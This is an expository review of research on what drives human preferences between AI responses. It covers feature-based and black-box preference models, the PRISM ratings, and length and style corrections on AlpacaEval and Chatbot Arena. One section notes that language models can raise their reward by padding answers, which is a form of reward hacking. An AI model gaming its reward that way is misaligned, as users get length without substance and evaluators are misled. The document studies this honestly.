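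Li and colleagues tested their weights by instructing four language models to show either the three most liked or the three least liked properties for each kind of prompt. Two of the researchers then judged responses to 80 prompts. Asking for the most liked properties raised the models' win rates by at most 4 points, which could be due to chance, while asking for the least liked ones lowered them by 2.5 to 20 points. Perhaps the models already showed the popular properties about as much as people wanted.

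The paper acknowledges that the regression assumes each property influences the choice independently, so it may miss interactions between properties. Neither separate weights for each kind of prompt nor ArmoRM's gate solves this.

### Features discovered in the data

Any hand-written list may omit something that raters care about. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead derived the features from the responses. They analysed seven datasets, including HH-RLHF, SHP, votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) and two collections of conversations about values, PRISM and Community Alignment. They tried to remove prompts with objectively correct answers, because correctness may dominate people's choices on those prompts and their method would probably not detect it.

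An existing model turns each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and the method subtracts one response's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, with only about four active for any pair. GPT-5 reads five pairs with high values on a feature and describes what distinguishes the responses, for example "uses emojis". A smaller model uses the description to label 300 other pairs, and the method keeps the feature only if these labels correlate with its values. None of these steps uses data on which response people preferred.

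The team then estimated how each feature affects the choice, using a separate logistic regression for each feature that controls only for length. Each published effect is the average change in a response's predicted chance of winning, in percentage points. Because the effects come from separate regressions, they are not the weights of one additive model. If friendly responses also tend to contain emojis, both features can be credited with the same votes.

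| Dataset | Feature | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainable options | −34 |
| Reddit (SHP) | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

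On Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues also found that direct, on-topic answers raise the win rate by 36 points.

LMArena's voters penalized refusals, whereas HH-RLHF's annotators preferred refusals of violent or illegal requests. The LMArena result is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that voters on the same website disliked responses that admitted limits. The contrast between the two groups could reflect their tastes or the context, since they also saw different prompts and responses. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) applied the same measure to people and newer language models. The effect of fulfilling a sensitive request was about 4 points lower for Claude Sonnet 4.5 than for people, and other models were closer to people.

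The list of features depends on how a dataset's responses were written. PRISM and Community Alignment gave people the same instructions for starting conversations. But PRISM took its responses from 21 models, which often differed in whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with diverse values, and those differed mainly in content. A regression can't estimate how people feel about refusals unless some pairs contain both a refusal and an answer.

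Movva and colleagues used the AUC to measure how well models predicted preferences. Given one pair in which the first response won and another in which the second won, the AUC is the chance that the model gives the first response a higher probability of winning in the pair it won. Guessing gives 0.5. A logistic regression on the sparse features averaged 0.672 across the datasets, and a black-box reward model with 3 billion parameters averaged 0.766. The regression therefore achieved about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

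They also achieve 84% of the improvement possible with the full embeddings, which implies that the full embeddings reach an AUC of about 0.70. So only about 0.03 of the 0.094 gap comes from replacing the embeddings with a few readable features. The other 0.06 is the difference between the embeddings and a network that reads the text itself, which suggests that much of the gap comes from information the embeddings lack or don't make easy to use.

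Annotators explained some of their choices in Community Alignment. A language model judged that 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for at least one of four inactive features. The discovered features therefore overlap with the reasons people give, though many explanations match none of the active ones.

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, found features by asking a language model for reasons to choose each option in a pair and condensing the reasons into a short list. For AI responses, a list of 15 features captured only 6% of the variation in embeddings, compared with 14% to 17% for moral dilemmas, films and wines. This measure ignores preferences, so the low figure doesn't mean that the list misses nearly everything people care about. The measure also compares responses drawn at random from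 the whole collection, so much of the variation is probably just a difference in topic.

### Adding readable features to a black box

In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) added four readable features to black-box models rather than replacing the models with a list. The features were length, toxicity, refusal and the similarity in meaning between response and prompt. They trained ten existing language models on HH-RLHF. Their formula has one term for the model's representation of the text, one for the features, and one for products of the two. The best model, a version of DeBERTa, had a pairwise accuracy of 72% without the features.

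| Added to the text | Pairwise accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72% | 0.74 |
| Refusal | 74% | 0.76 |
| Length | 75% | 0.77 |
| Similarity | 77% | 0.79 |
| Toxicity | 78% | 0.80 |
| All four | 83% | 0.84 |

The other nine models also improved, by 7 to 10 points. The paper doesn't publish the weights of the features.

These gains are surprisingly large, given that the chosen and rejected responses hardly differ on the four features. Their average lengths, for example, are 956 and 940 characters. A model that reads the whole response could also work out its length, or whether it is a refusal, without being given those features. The 83% figure needs independent confirmation because it is well above the limit of 60% to 70% that Lambert and colleagues gave for older preference datasets.

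The four features seem to overlap, since their separate gains in accuracy sum to 16 points and their joint gain is 11. Oprea and Bâra attribute the improvement partly to interactions, because each feature is weak alone and all four together help most. But features whose effects only add up would also help more together than separately.

The refusal feature is a better hint of an interaction. Chosen and rejected responses have almost the same refusal rate, about 72% to 73%. This is implausibly high for the dataset, so the indicator probably picks up much more than refusals. When only one response in a pair refuses, it is the chosen one about as often as the rejected one, so a single fixed weight on refusal, used alone, would predict preferences barely better than chance. But if refusing is good for harmful requests and bad for harmless ones, a model that combines refusal with the text could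 benefit from the feature.

This would be context dependence, since a property of the prompt changes the weight of refusal. Confirming it would require a model trained on the same data without the product terms, which the paper doesn't report. The 2-point gain may also be a chance difference between training runs.

### What a gap in fit can mean

| Study | Readable features | Black box | Measure |
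|---|---|---|---|
| Go and colleagues, HH-RLHF | 74.2% | 58.8% | Wins according to Claude 2 |
| Li and colleagues | 78.1% | None | Accuracy, possibly on fitted pairs |
| Movva and colleagues | 0.672 | 0.766 | AUC |
| Oprea and Bâra | 83% with text | 72% | Pairwise accuracy |

The black box's lead over a weighted sum measures how far people's preferences depart from additivity only if the black box predicts about as well as possible. In the first row, the weighted sum scored higher, probably because the black box had too little data.

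The black box can also have a real lead for reasons other than interactions between features. In the earlier example with a faulty scorer, the predictor was right 65% of the time, and a black box that recognised correctness perfectly would have been right 80% of the time. Interactions can't explain that 15-point gap, because only one attribute affects the choice. A missing feature has the same effect. If raters care about correctness and the list doesn't include it, a network that can detect errors will predict better even if preferences are perfectly additive.

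The black box may also predict better because the effect of a feature is nonlinear. A single weight on length, for example, can't represent an ideal length. The black box also has an advantage when a feature's weight should vary with the prompt but the regression pools all prompts together.

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* presents a reward model that adds up sparse features taken from inside a language model, and reports that it outperforms standard reward models. This is another reason not to blame the weighted sum when a feature-based predictor does poorly. A weighted sum can evidently do very well if its features are rich enough, though such features may themselves contain interactions between simpler attributes.

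For the same reason, a small gap is weak evidence that preferences are additive in simple attributes. As with ArmoRM, a score for overall helpfulness may already include an interaction between length and correctness. The gap may also be small because the data contain few long wrong answers, or because it is measured in pairwise accuracy, which can miss interactions that change only the size of the difference in reward between two responses.

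A more informative comparison keeps the feature scores fixed and changes only the formula. An analyst would fit a weighted sum, then allow curved terms, and then add products of features or use decision trees, both of which can represent interactions. Missing features and scoring mistakes would make all of these models less accurate, so an improvement on held-out pairs at the last step would be better evidence of an interaction. Curved terms come before interactions because a curved effect can look like an interaction when features are correlated.

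Go et al., Li et al. and Movva et al. combined their features only by weighted sums. Oprea and Bâra included terms that multiply features by the text representation, but none that multiply features by one another. PRISM also contains people's own attribute ratings, so researchers can compare an additive model with boosted decision trees on the same scores.

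## The PRISM ratings: an additive model compared with a flexible one

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) fitted a weighted sum and boosted decision trees to the same ratings from PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated responses from 21 language models. Comparing the two fits comes close to a direct test for interactions between attributes. The first version of the working paper is dated 23 October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check or respond to it.

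### How people rated the responses

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected the data for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* in November and December 2023. They asked each participant for six conversations, with two about anything, two about something important to the participant's values and two about something controversial. In each conversation, up to four randomly chosen models answered the opening prompt. The participant rated each answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded its position as a number from 1 to 100 that the participant did not see. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model.

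Kirk and colleagues told the models to keep answers to about 50 words, partly so that length would not distort people's preferences. The models often wrote more, and a hard limit on output cut some answers off, so about 13% of the responses Chen and colleagues analysed end mid-sentence.

A few participants happened to rate the same response to the same prompt more than once. Each person's repeated scores differed by a median of 1 point and a mean of 5.8. One person scored an identical greeting from three models 97, 93 and 97. But *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found 44 cases in PRISM in which a person's scores for an identical response from the same model were 15 to 90 points apart. Exact repeats are presumably often short stock replies, so ratings of more substantial answers may be noisier. Kirk and colleagues recommend treating gaps of less than 5 to 10 points as ties.

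Participants also scored attributes such as factuality and creativity, but only for the model they had rated highest. A model that compares two responses can't use these scores, because the rejected response has none. Chen and colleagues therefore computed 12 features from the text of 29,347 responses to opening prompts.

### Twelve features and their weights

Seven of the features stand for attributes that PRISM's survey asked about, and the survey didn't mention the other five. The last column shows how many points the rating changes when a feature rises by one standard deviation.

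| Feature | Survey attribute | How the program measures it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Helpful | Similarity in meaning to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Coherence | Well written | Absence of defects such as a cut-off ending | +1.58 |
| Similarity to self-description | Reflects my values | Similarity to what the participant wrote about themselves | +0.83 |
| Viewpoint markers | Multiple viewpoints | Phrases such as "on the other hand" | +0.65 |
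| Caution markers | Safe | Phrases such as "be careful" | +0.05 |
| Lexical diversity | Creative | Variety of vocabulary | −0.07 |
| Informational density | Factual | Numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | −0.51 |
| Length | None | Logarithm of the word count | +5.56 |
| Lists and headings | None | Number of list, heading and bold lines | +1.93 |
| Positive sentiment | None | Score from a sentiment program | +0.19 |
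| Validation phrases | None | Phrases such as "great question" | +0.09 |
| Refusal language | None | Phrases such as "I cannot answer" or "as an AI" | −2.14 |

These weights come from a linear model of the ratings:

rating = conversation effect + w₁ × x₁ + … + w₁₂ × x₁₂ + model effect + position effect + error

The conversation effect absorbs everything that responses to the same prompt share, including the rater's generosity, so it cancels in a comparison between two of them. The model effect is the general popularity of the language model that wrote the response. Including it means that the weight on length doesn't simply reflect popular models writing longer answers. The position effect accounts for where the response appeared on the screen.

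If response A is one standard deviation longer than B, one standard deviation less relevant and otherwise equal, its predicted rating is 1.87 points higher (5.56 − 3.69). Even the "linear" model is not linear in word count, because it uses the logarithm of length. Going from 30 to 60 words therefore adds as much to the predicted rating as going from 60 to 120.

The weight on length doesn't show that padding an answer would raise its rating by 5.56 points. Nobody varied length while holding the content fixed, and a longer answer may explain more. Participants perceived longer responses as more factual and as covering more viewpoints. In later turns, where people compared two responses from the same language model, length still had the largest weight, although it fell to 1.84. The weights on relevance, coherence and refusal language kept their signs.

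Kirk and colleagues had run a simpler regression on PRISM, without conversation or model effects. In that regression, containing a list adds 7.2 points to a response's predicted rating, and containing a line break subtracts 10.8. Since a list nearly always contains line breaks, its net effect is about −3.6 points, whereas Chen and colleagues' weight for lists and headings is positive. The two studies code formatting differently, but part of the penalty for line breaks may also be due to the language models that used them most, rather than to the line breaks themselves.

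Model and position effects alone explain 19.5% of the variation among ratings within a conversation. Adding the seven features that stand for survey attributes raises this to 22.6%, adding only the other five raises it to 23.1%, and adding all 12 raises it to 25.6%. Together, the features add 6.1 percentage points, less than a third of what model and position explain. This somewhat understates the features' contribution, because any variation that both the features and the model effects could explain is counted under the model effects. For example, if people like a language model because all its answers are relevant, its model effect already includes most of that preference. But the language models probably also differ in ways that the 12 features don't measure, such as accuracy, and the model effects include those differences too.

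### The weighted sum against boosted trees

To test the models' predictions, Chen and colleagues used the 1,309 participants with at least four conversations. They divided them into ten groups, fitted each model on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated the procedure three times. The models therefore had to order responses for people they had no data on. When calculating accuracy, Chen and colleagues excluded pairs with equal ratings and weighted all participants equally. The models used all the features except similarity to the participant's own self-description, which the researchers replaced with similarity to a common pool of participants' texts.

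| Model | Pairwise accuracy | Gain over the first row, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum fitted to ratings | 65.8% | |
| Weighted sum fitted to pairs | about 66.2% | 0.35 (0.12 to 0.62) |
| Boosted trees fitted to pairs | about 66.9% | 1.11 (0.73 to 1.52) |

The second model is a pairwise logistic regression, as in Bradley-Terry. It has the same additive form as the first, so its gain of 0.35 points comes from the target of the fit. Fitting a model to ratings means matching the size of every gap between them, so participants who use the whole slider influence the weights more than those who stay between 60 and 80. The logistic model is fitted only to which response in each pair got the higher rating.

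The choice of outcome to predict can even change the sign of a weight. In *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*, Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) fitted regressions to PRISM using attribute scores from Google's Perspective API, a program that rates the tone of comments. Toxicity lowered a response's expected score but raised its chance of being the top-rated response. Perhaps people disagreed about toxic responses, so these responses often scored very badly but sometimes won. The team also fitted the logarithm of the score rather than the score itself, which gives very low scores more influence.

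Comparing the second and third rows is therefore the fair test of the formula. Boosted trees beat the pairwise weighted sum by 0.76 points (interval 0.43 to 1.10), or about 8 more correct pairs per thousand. The gain ranged only from 0.67 to 0.87 across the three repetitions, so a lucky division of the participants is unlikely to explain it. But the intervals treat the fitted models as fixed, so they leave out the uncertainty from training on a different sample.

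The weighted sum's improvement over guessing, which would achieve 50%, is about 95% as large as the boosted trees' improvement. For these features and this much data, a more flexible formula makes little difference to the order of responses.

### What the 0.76 points contain

Boosting adds up many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the trees before it. One tree might test only whether a response has more than 40 words. Several such trees together can make the predicted score rise with length up to 80 words and stay flat after that. If each tree uses only one feature, their sum is still an additive model. A tree can represent an interaction if it tests more than one feature, such as length and then, for long responses only, whether the ending is cut off.

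PRISM offers a plausible case of each. Readers may lose interest in a long answer, so the benefit of length levels off for everyone. They may also object more to a cut-off ending in a long answer than in a short one, because they have spent more time reading it. Either effect would make the longest responses score lower than a straight line predicts. An analyst could easily mistake one for the other, because the output limit mostly cuts off long answers and the data would contain few short answers that are cut off. Chen and colleagues report that boosting can represent nonlinear interactions, but the 0.76 points don't show that it found any.

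The gain may also include effects other than curves and interactions between attributes. The inputs apparently include which language model wrote each response, so the trees could learn that extra length helps one model's answers more than another's, even though participants didn't know which model they were rating. That difference might reflect an unmeasured attribute, such as whether the extra sentences are true.

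The boosted trees also take a pair of responses as input and are trained on each pair in both orders. Their prediction doesn't have to be the difference between two rewards. They could predict that response A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, which no reward model can do. Some of the 0.76 points might come from such patterns.

An additive model with a free curve for each feature would separate these parts. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes these generalised additive models and an extension that adds terms for pairs of features. The Explainable Boosting Machine, which *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) aims to improve, fits both kinds of term. It improves each feature's curve in turn with a shallow tree, then adds terms for pairs of features whose interaction improves the fit.

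Applied to PRISM, the model would give each response a reward and pass the difference between two rewards through the logistic function. The analysis could then proceed in steps, with the same participants held out each time:

1. Fit the pairwise weighted sum, which has one weight per feature.
2. Replace each weight with a curve. Any gain over the first step comes from curvature, and the model is still additive.
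3. Add terms for pairs of text features. A further gain is evidence of interactions.
4. Allow terms that combine a text feature with the language model that wrote the response.
5. Compare the result with the boosted trees that Chen and colleagues used. What remains comes from more complicated interactions, from patterns that no reward can represent, or from differences in how well the two methods learn.

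If curves alone added 0.6 points, for example, everything else would account for only about 0.16. The analyst should also report the log-likelihood at each step, because some interactions may not show up in pairwise accuracy.

With yes-or-no features the second step is unnecessary, because two points always lie on a straight line. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) used four such features, including urgency and effort, to predict when people wanted AI help with writing. Average accuracy was 59.5% with all six products of two features added and 59.7% without them. In the best-performing model, the products received 61.7% of the "importance", a measure of how much a model relies on each input. But a product of two features contains information about each of them, so a model can rely on it heavily even when the features don't interact. Held-out performance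 is better evidence of whether they interact, although the average here includes at least one kind of model, a random forest, that can find interactions without being given the products.

### How much the small gain says about additivity

A flexible model can find interactions only between the features it is given, and none of the 12 features measures correctness. Informational density was meant to stand for factual content, but it counts numbers and capitalised words, so a false date raises it as much as a true one. If PRISM's participants liked long answers that were correct and disliked long answers that were wrong, neither model could represent this.

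The instruction to write about 50 words may also make the weighted sum look better than it would elsewhere, because most curves are nearly straight over a narrow range. Assistants in 2026 routinely write answers many times as long, and a preference for longer answers that holds at around 50 words could well reverse at 1,000. Formatting may also have a different effect in longer answers, since an answer of 50 words has little room for headings.

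Noise in the ratings also shrinks the gap between the two models. When Kirk and colleagues compared PRISM with Chatbot Arena, about 20% of PRISM's comparisons were between responses rated within 5 points of each other. Chen and colleagues excluded only exact ties, so the other close pairs stayed in their data. Many of these pairs are probably close to random, and a better formula can't help much in predicting them. If a fifth of the test pairs were pure chance, an overall accuracy of 65.8% would mean about 70% on the rest, and the gain of 0.76 points would be about 0.95 on those pairs.

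A large network that takes the text as input does no better on roughly comparable data. *PEBS* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on PRISM put 64.0% of pairs from new users in the right order. The two studies used different pairs, so the weighted sum's 2-point lead means little. The weighted sum also uses the identity of the language model that wrote each response, an advantage that would disappear in practice. A developer training a new model needs to compare several responses from that one model, so the model's general popularity can't help to rank them.

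In PRISM's later turns, which come closer to that situation, people compared two responses from the same language model. The weights from the opening turn gave the preferred response the higher score in 54.8% of 17,908 pairs. These pairs are harder because the responses are more alike, but the drop from 65.8% suggests that much of the weighted sum's accuracy comes from capturing which models people like.

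### Weights that change with the conversation

Chen and colleagues also let five of the weights vary with conversation type and prompt length. The table shows the clearest changes, in rating points per standard deviation of the feature. Changes for conversation types are relative to unguided conversations.

| Feature | Condition | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Controversial topic | +1.68 |
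| Length | Topic related to values | +0.96 |
| Length | Prompt one standard deviation longer | +1.38 |
| Relevance | Controversial topic | −1.43 |
| Refusal language | Controversial topic | +1.18 |
| Caution markers | Prompt one standard deviation longer | +0.49 |

Compared with an average unguided prompt, a prompt on a controversial topic that is one standard deviation longer raises the weight on length by 3.06 points (1.68 + 1.38), more than half of the average weight of 5.56. The weight on refusal language is negative and the change is positive, so people penalise refusals less when the topic is controversial. They may accept a chatbot's refusal to take sides on abortion but not its refusal to recommend a film. The weight on lists and headings showed no clear change.

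All these conditions are properties of the prompt, so the results are evidence of context dependence rather than interactions. Prompt length and conversation type are not among the listed inputs for the prediction test, so the boosted trees probably had no direct way to use these shifts, whereas a gate like ArmoRM's could use them.

Kyrychenko and colleagues found a similar pattern with different attributes. They combined scores for reasoning and nuance, which were highly correlated, into one variable that runs from 0 to 1, and measured how much it raised a response's odds of getting the top rating. Their coefficients imply that a rise of 0.1 in this variable increases the odds by about 8% in unguided conversations, 14% in those about values and 16% in controversial ones. They report higher figures, up to 33%, because they divide the effect of a rise from 0 to 1 by ten, which overstates the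 effect of a small rise in a logistic model.

Since that regression doesn't control for length, and a reply needs some length to be nuanced, both studies may be measuring the same preference. Either way, both suggest that people want fuller answers to contested questions.

### Named attributes and measured features

Before the conversations, PRISM's participants used sliders to say how important each attribute was to them. Chen and colleagues tested whether the attributes a person called more important had larger weights in that person's ratings, for example whether the safety feature had a larger weight for someone who cared more about safety than about other attributes. They did this for all seven survey attributes, using each person's importance scores relative to their own average. The mean effect of stated importance on the weights was 0.09, with a standard error of 0.08 (p = 0.30),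 so it could easily be zero.

People may not know their own preferences, or the text features may be bad measures of the attributes. To check the second possibility, Chen and colleagues replaced the text features with perceived attributes, which were each language model's average scores from other participants for factuality, safety and so on. With this change, stated importance did predict the weights. When the statistical model included both kinds of measure, the mean effect was 0.85 (standard error 0.23) for the perceived attributes and 0.00 for the text features.

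A general preference for good models doesn't explain this result. When the researchers matched each stated priority with the wrong attribute, such as safety with creativity, the mean effect fell to −0.06. They also removed the overall quality that the seven perceived attributes share, and a mean effect of 0.29 remained.

The comparison is still uneven because the perceived scores average many people's judgements, which removes noise, while a text feature describes one response. The perceived attributes may owe some of their advantage to this averaging, but we can't tell how much from the data. The scores also come only from responses people had chosen. Across the 21 language models, the seven attributes have an average correlation of 0.92.

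Even so, most of the text features are weakly associated with the attributes they stand for. After controlling for the other features, informational density had a standardised association of only 0.01 with perceived factuality, compared with 0.09 for length. Caution markers had an association of −0.01 with perceived safety. Coherence and viewpoint markers were more strongly associated with their own attributes, at 0.09 and 0.08.

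The near-zero weight on caution markers therefore shows that phrases such as "be careful" don't raise ratings, but it is weak evidence of how much people value safety. Similarly, an interaction between caution markers and length would not be an interaction between safety and length.

### Stable personal weights that are hard to use

People seem to differ in their weights. Chen and colleagues estimated how much each weight varies between participants and between conversations by the same participant. They measured ratings in units of each person's own spread, so that people who used more of the slider wouldn't appear to have stronger preferences.

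On this scale, the average weight on length is 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers, other things being equal. The weights on refusal language, coherence, informational density, and lists and headings also differed between people, even after a correction for testing 12 features.

The evidence depends on the statistical model, since a second method with fewer assumptions gave an interval for length that included zero. However, participants' comments support the result. Those whose feedback on other conversations asked for shorter answers gave length less weight, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. This held even when the researchers used only feedback from earlier conversations. Their program for detecting such requests missed roughly four in five, so the true relationship may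 be stronger, although such errors can also make an estimate too large.

Accounting for these differences hardly improves predictions. The table shows how much each kind of personal information changed the weighted sum's accuracy on conversations that were not used to fit it.

| Information added | Change in accuracy, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Requests in the person's feedback on other conversations | +0.13 (0.02 to 0.24) |
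| Which language models the person liked in other conversations | +0.13 (−0.04 to 0.30) |
| Personal weights learned from other conversations | −0.02 (−0.18 to 0.14) |
| Stated importance of attributes | −0.23 (−0.45 to 0.00) |
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 (−0.85 to −0.26) |

Adding the most helpful personal information gained 0.13 points, compared with 1.11 for using boosted trees without any. Chen and colleagues tried about a dozen additions and did not correct the intervals for the number tried, so even the gain in the first row may be due to chance.

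The likely reason is that there is too little data on each person. A participant with six conversations, the median, supplies about 22 ratings, which is very few for estimating 12 weights. The weight on length also varies as much between one person's conversations as it does between people. When the researchers split each participant's conversations into random halves and estimated the weights from each half, the average correlation between the two sets was only 0.02. In simulations where people did differ by the estimated amount, the correlation for length was still only 0.04. The failure to predict is therefore compatible with real differences between people. A few months before this analysis appeared, *PRISM-X* (2026) had already tested personalised training with human and simulated users.

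Personal weights slightly reduced the error in predicted ratings, by 2.1 squared points, but didn't improve the order of the responses. Suppose a participant likes long answers twice as much as average. A pooled model already ranks the longer of two otherwise equal answers first, so doubling the weight brings the predicted gap closer to the real one without changing the order. The order changes only when another feature raises the shorter answer's predicted rating enough, or when the participant is one of the few who prefer short answers.

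## Separating length and style from quality

In PRISM, length had the largest weight of the 12 features, and voters on Chatbot Arena also tend to choose the longer of two answers. Some voters may simply like long answers or take length as a sign of effort. But a longer answer may also explain more, and a voter who cares only about content will often choose it too. A fitted weight on length is hard to interpret because it combines these two effects.

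The difference matters in training because a language model may be able to raise its reward by padding, which adds length without content, even if raters liked long answers only for their content. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) was an early study of length in RLHF. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) cites it among several papers in which reward models, or the language models trained on them, improved significantly just because responses got longer.

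ArmoRM deals with verbosity by subtracting a fixed share of the verbosity score. Two public leaderboards instead estimate the effect of length by regression and remove it from their results.

### Predicting the win rate at equal length

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions. The model under test and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer every instruction. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, then estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. The judge's preferences are meant to approximate human preferences.

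Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, model the log-odds of a win as a sum of three terms:

log-odds of a win = model term + φ × tanh(d / s) + instruction term

The model term is the general difference in quality between the tested model and the baseline. In the length term, d is the length of the tested model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of these differences, and φ is a coefficient to estimate. The tanh function flattens out, with a value of 0.76 at one standard deviation and 0.96 at two, so each further increase in length counts for less. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others.

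Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulty of each instruction once, from all the models together. They then fit the remaining terms separately for each model, so adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change the other models' scores. To correct a win rate, they set d to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all instructions.

Suppose φ is 0.8 (an invented value, since the paper gives none) and the other two terms are zero. An answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's then has a 65% chance of winning, which falls to 50% when d is set to zero.

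To test the correction, the team prompted models to answer as concisely or in as much detail as possible. The table shows their win rates against the baseline's standard answers.

| | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, corrected | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1, corrected | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |
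| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, corrected | 23.0% | 23.7% | 23.2% |

For Mixtral, the correction removes nearly all the effect of the request. For Claude 2.1, it only narrows the range of win rates from 15 percentage points to 12. The win rates are compatible with two explanations: Claude 2.1's detailed answers could have contained more useful information, or the formula could have removed only part of the judge's preference for length.

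The correction also changed the leaderboard. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were on average 44% shorter than the baseline's, rose 20 places. A Mistral-based model from the company Snorkel, whose answers were 28% longer than the baseline's, fell 8.

Correcting AlpacaEval for length raised its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although with a p-value of 0.07 the improvement could be due to chance. Chatbot Arena's ranking came from human votes and did not yet correct for length. The closer match therefore suggests that GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval's judge, favoured long answers more than people did, though people may have favoured them too.

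*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's corrected win rate still varied between 23% and 29% when the requested length changed. It argues that the right length is unclear for many prompts, so a benchmark should state the desired length.

### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena's correction uses human votes. The site's ranking is a Bradley-Terry model in which each language model, rather than each response, has a score β. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the group that ran the site, added four style terms:

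log-odds that A beats B = β(A) − β(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

The z values describe how the two answers differ in length, headings, bold text and lists, and the γ values are the coefficients. For length, LMSYS starts from

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

and then rescales it. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) differ by only 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases.

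| Style terms in the model | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | | | |

A length coefficient of 0.249 means that an answer one unit longer than an otherwise evenly matched one wins 56% of the time. One unit is presumably one standard deviation, as is usual with such rescaling.

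The coefficient for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 when the model also includes length, so nearly three quarters of the apparent effect of lists came from length or things that go with it. The length coefficient might shrink too if LMSYS could add a measure of correctness or depth, but the votes don't include one.

| Rank | No correction | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
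| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant style factor and that formatting was secondary. The coefficients support this, but Claude 3 Opus gains more from correcting for formatting alone than for length alone. The change in a model's score depends on both the coefficient and how far the model's style differs from its rivals'. Ranks can exaggerate small changes in score because many models have similar scores. Before the correction, five models shared sixth place.

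A later extension added emojis and tone. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, used a Gemini model to sort responses into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but very negative responses also beat them 54% of the time. Arena, as the site is now called, suggests that many of the votes for very negative responses followed requests such as "Roast me". If so, the effect of tone depends on the prompt, and a single coefficient for each tone averages over very different requests.

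Arena's *FAQ* still describes style control as a set of extra features in a Bradley-Terry model. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy last updated in April 2026, the ranking code is public, so outsiders can check the style correction on the votes that Arena releases.

In May 2026 Arena used the same method to correct for two other biases, adding one term for each. It had begun turning some ordinary chats into comparisons between two models. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that votes in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and also favoured models from the organisation whose model had written the previous turns. Correcting for position is easier to defend than correcting for length, because moving an answer from right to left doesn't change its content.

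Corrections to the leaderboard don't change the votes. Arena introduced AutoEvals in July 2026, which rank language models using reward models based on millions of its users' preferences, according to its *Product Changelog*. Unless their training corrects for style, these reward models have presumably learned the voters' preference for length.

### When the correction removes quality

Suppose model B's answers are one unit longer than model A's and B wins 60% of such comparisons, a log-odds gap of 0.41. Subtracting LMSYS's length coefficient of 0.249 leaves 0.16, or a 54% win rate. That is the better measure of substance if the extra length is padding that voters happen to like. But the regression makes the same adjustment when the extra length is a worked example they needed, and then 60% is the better measure.

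The β scores already account for some models writing better answers overall, so most of the evidence for the length coefficient comes from prompts on which the difference in length between two models is larger or smaller than usual. But one model may have had more to say on those prompts. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where a step-by-step explanation could make an answer both longer and better.

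Dubois and colleagues treat length as an undesirable mediator, an unwanted step in the causal chain from the model to the judgement. Setting the length difference to zero removes every effect that passes through length, including that of useful content that only fits in a longer answer. They acknowledge that their method assumes people want to compare models as if their answers had the same length. This comparison is sensible for a summary with a word limit, but when a question needs a long proof, it is hard to say what the model with the shorter answer would have written at the same length.

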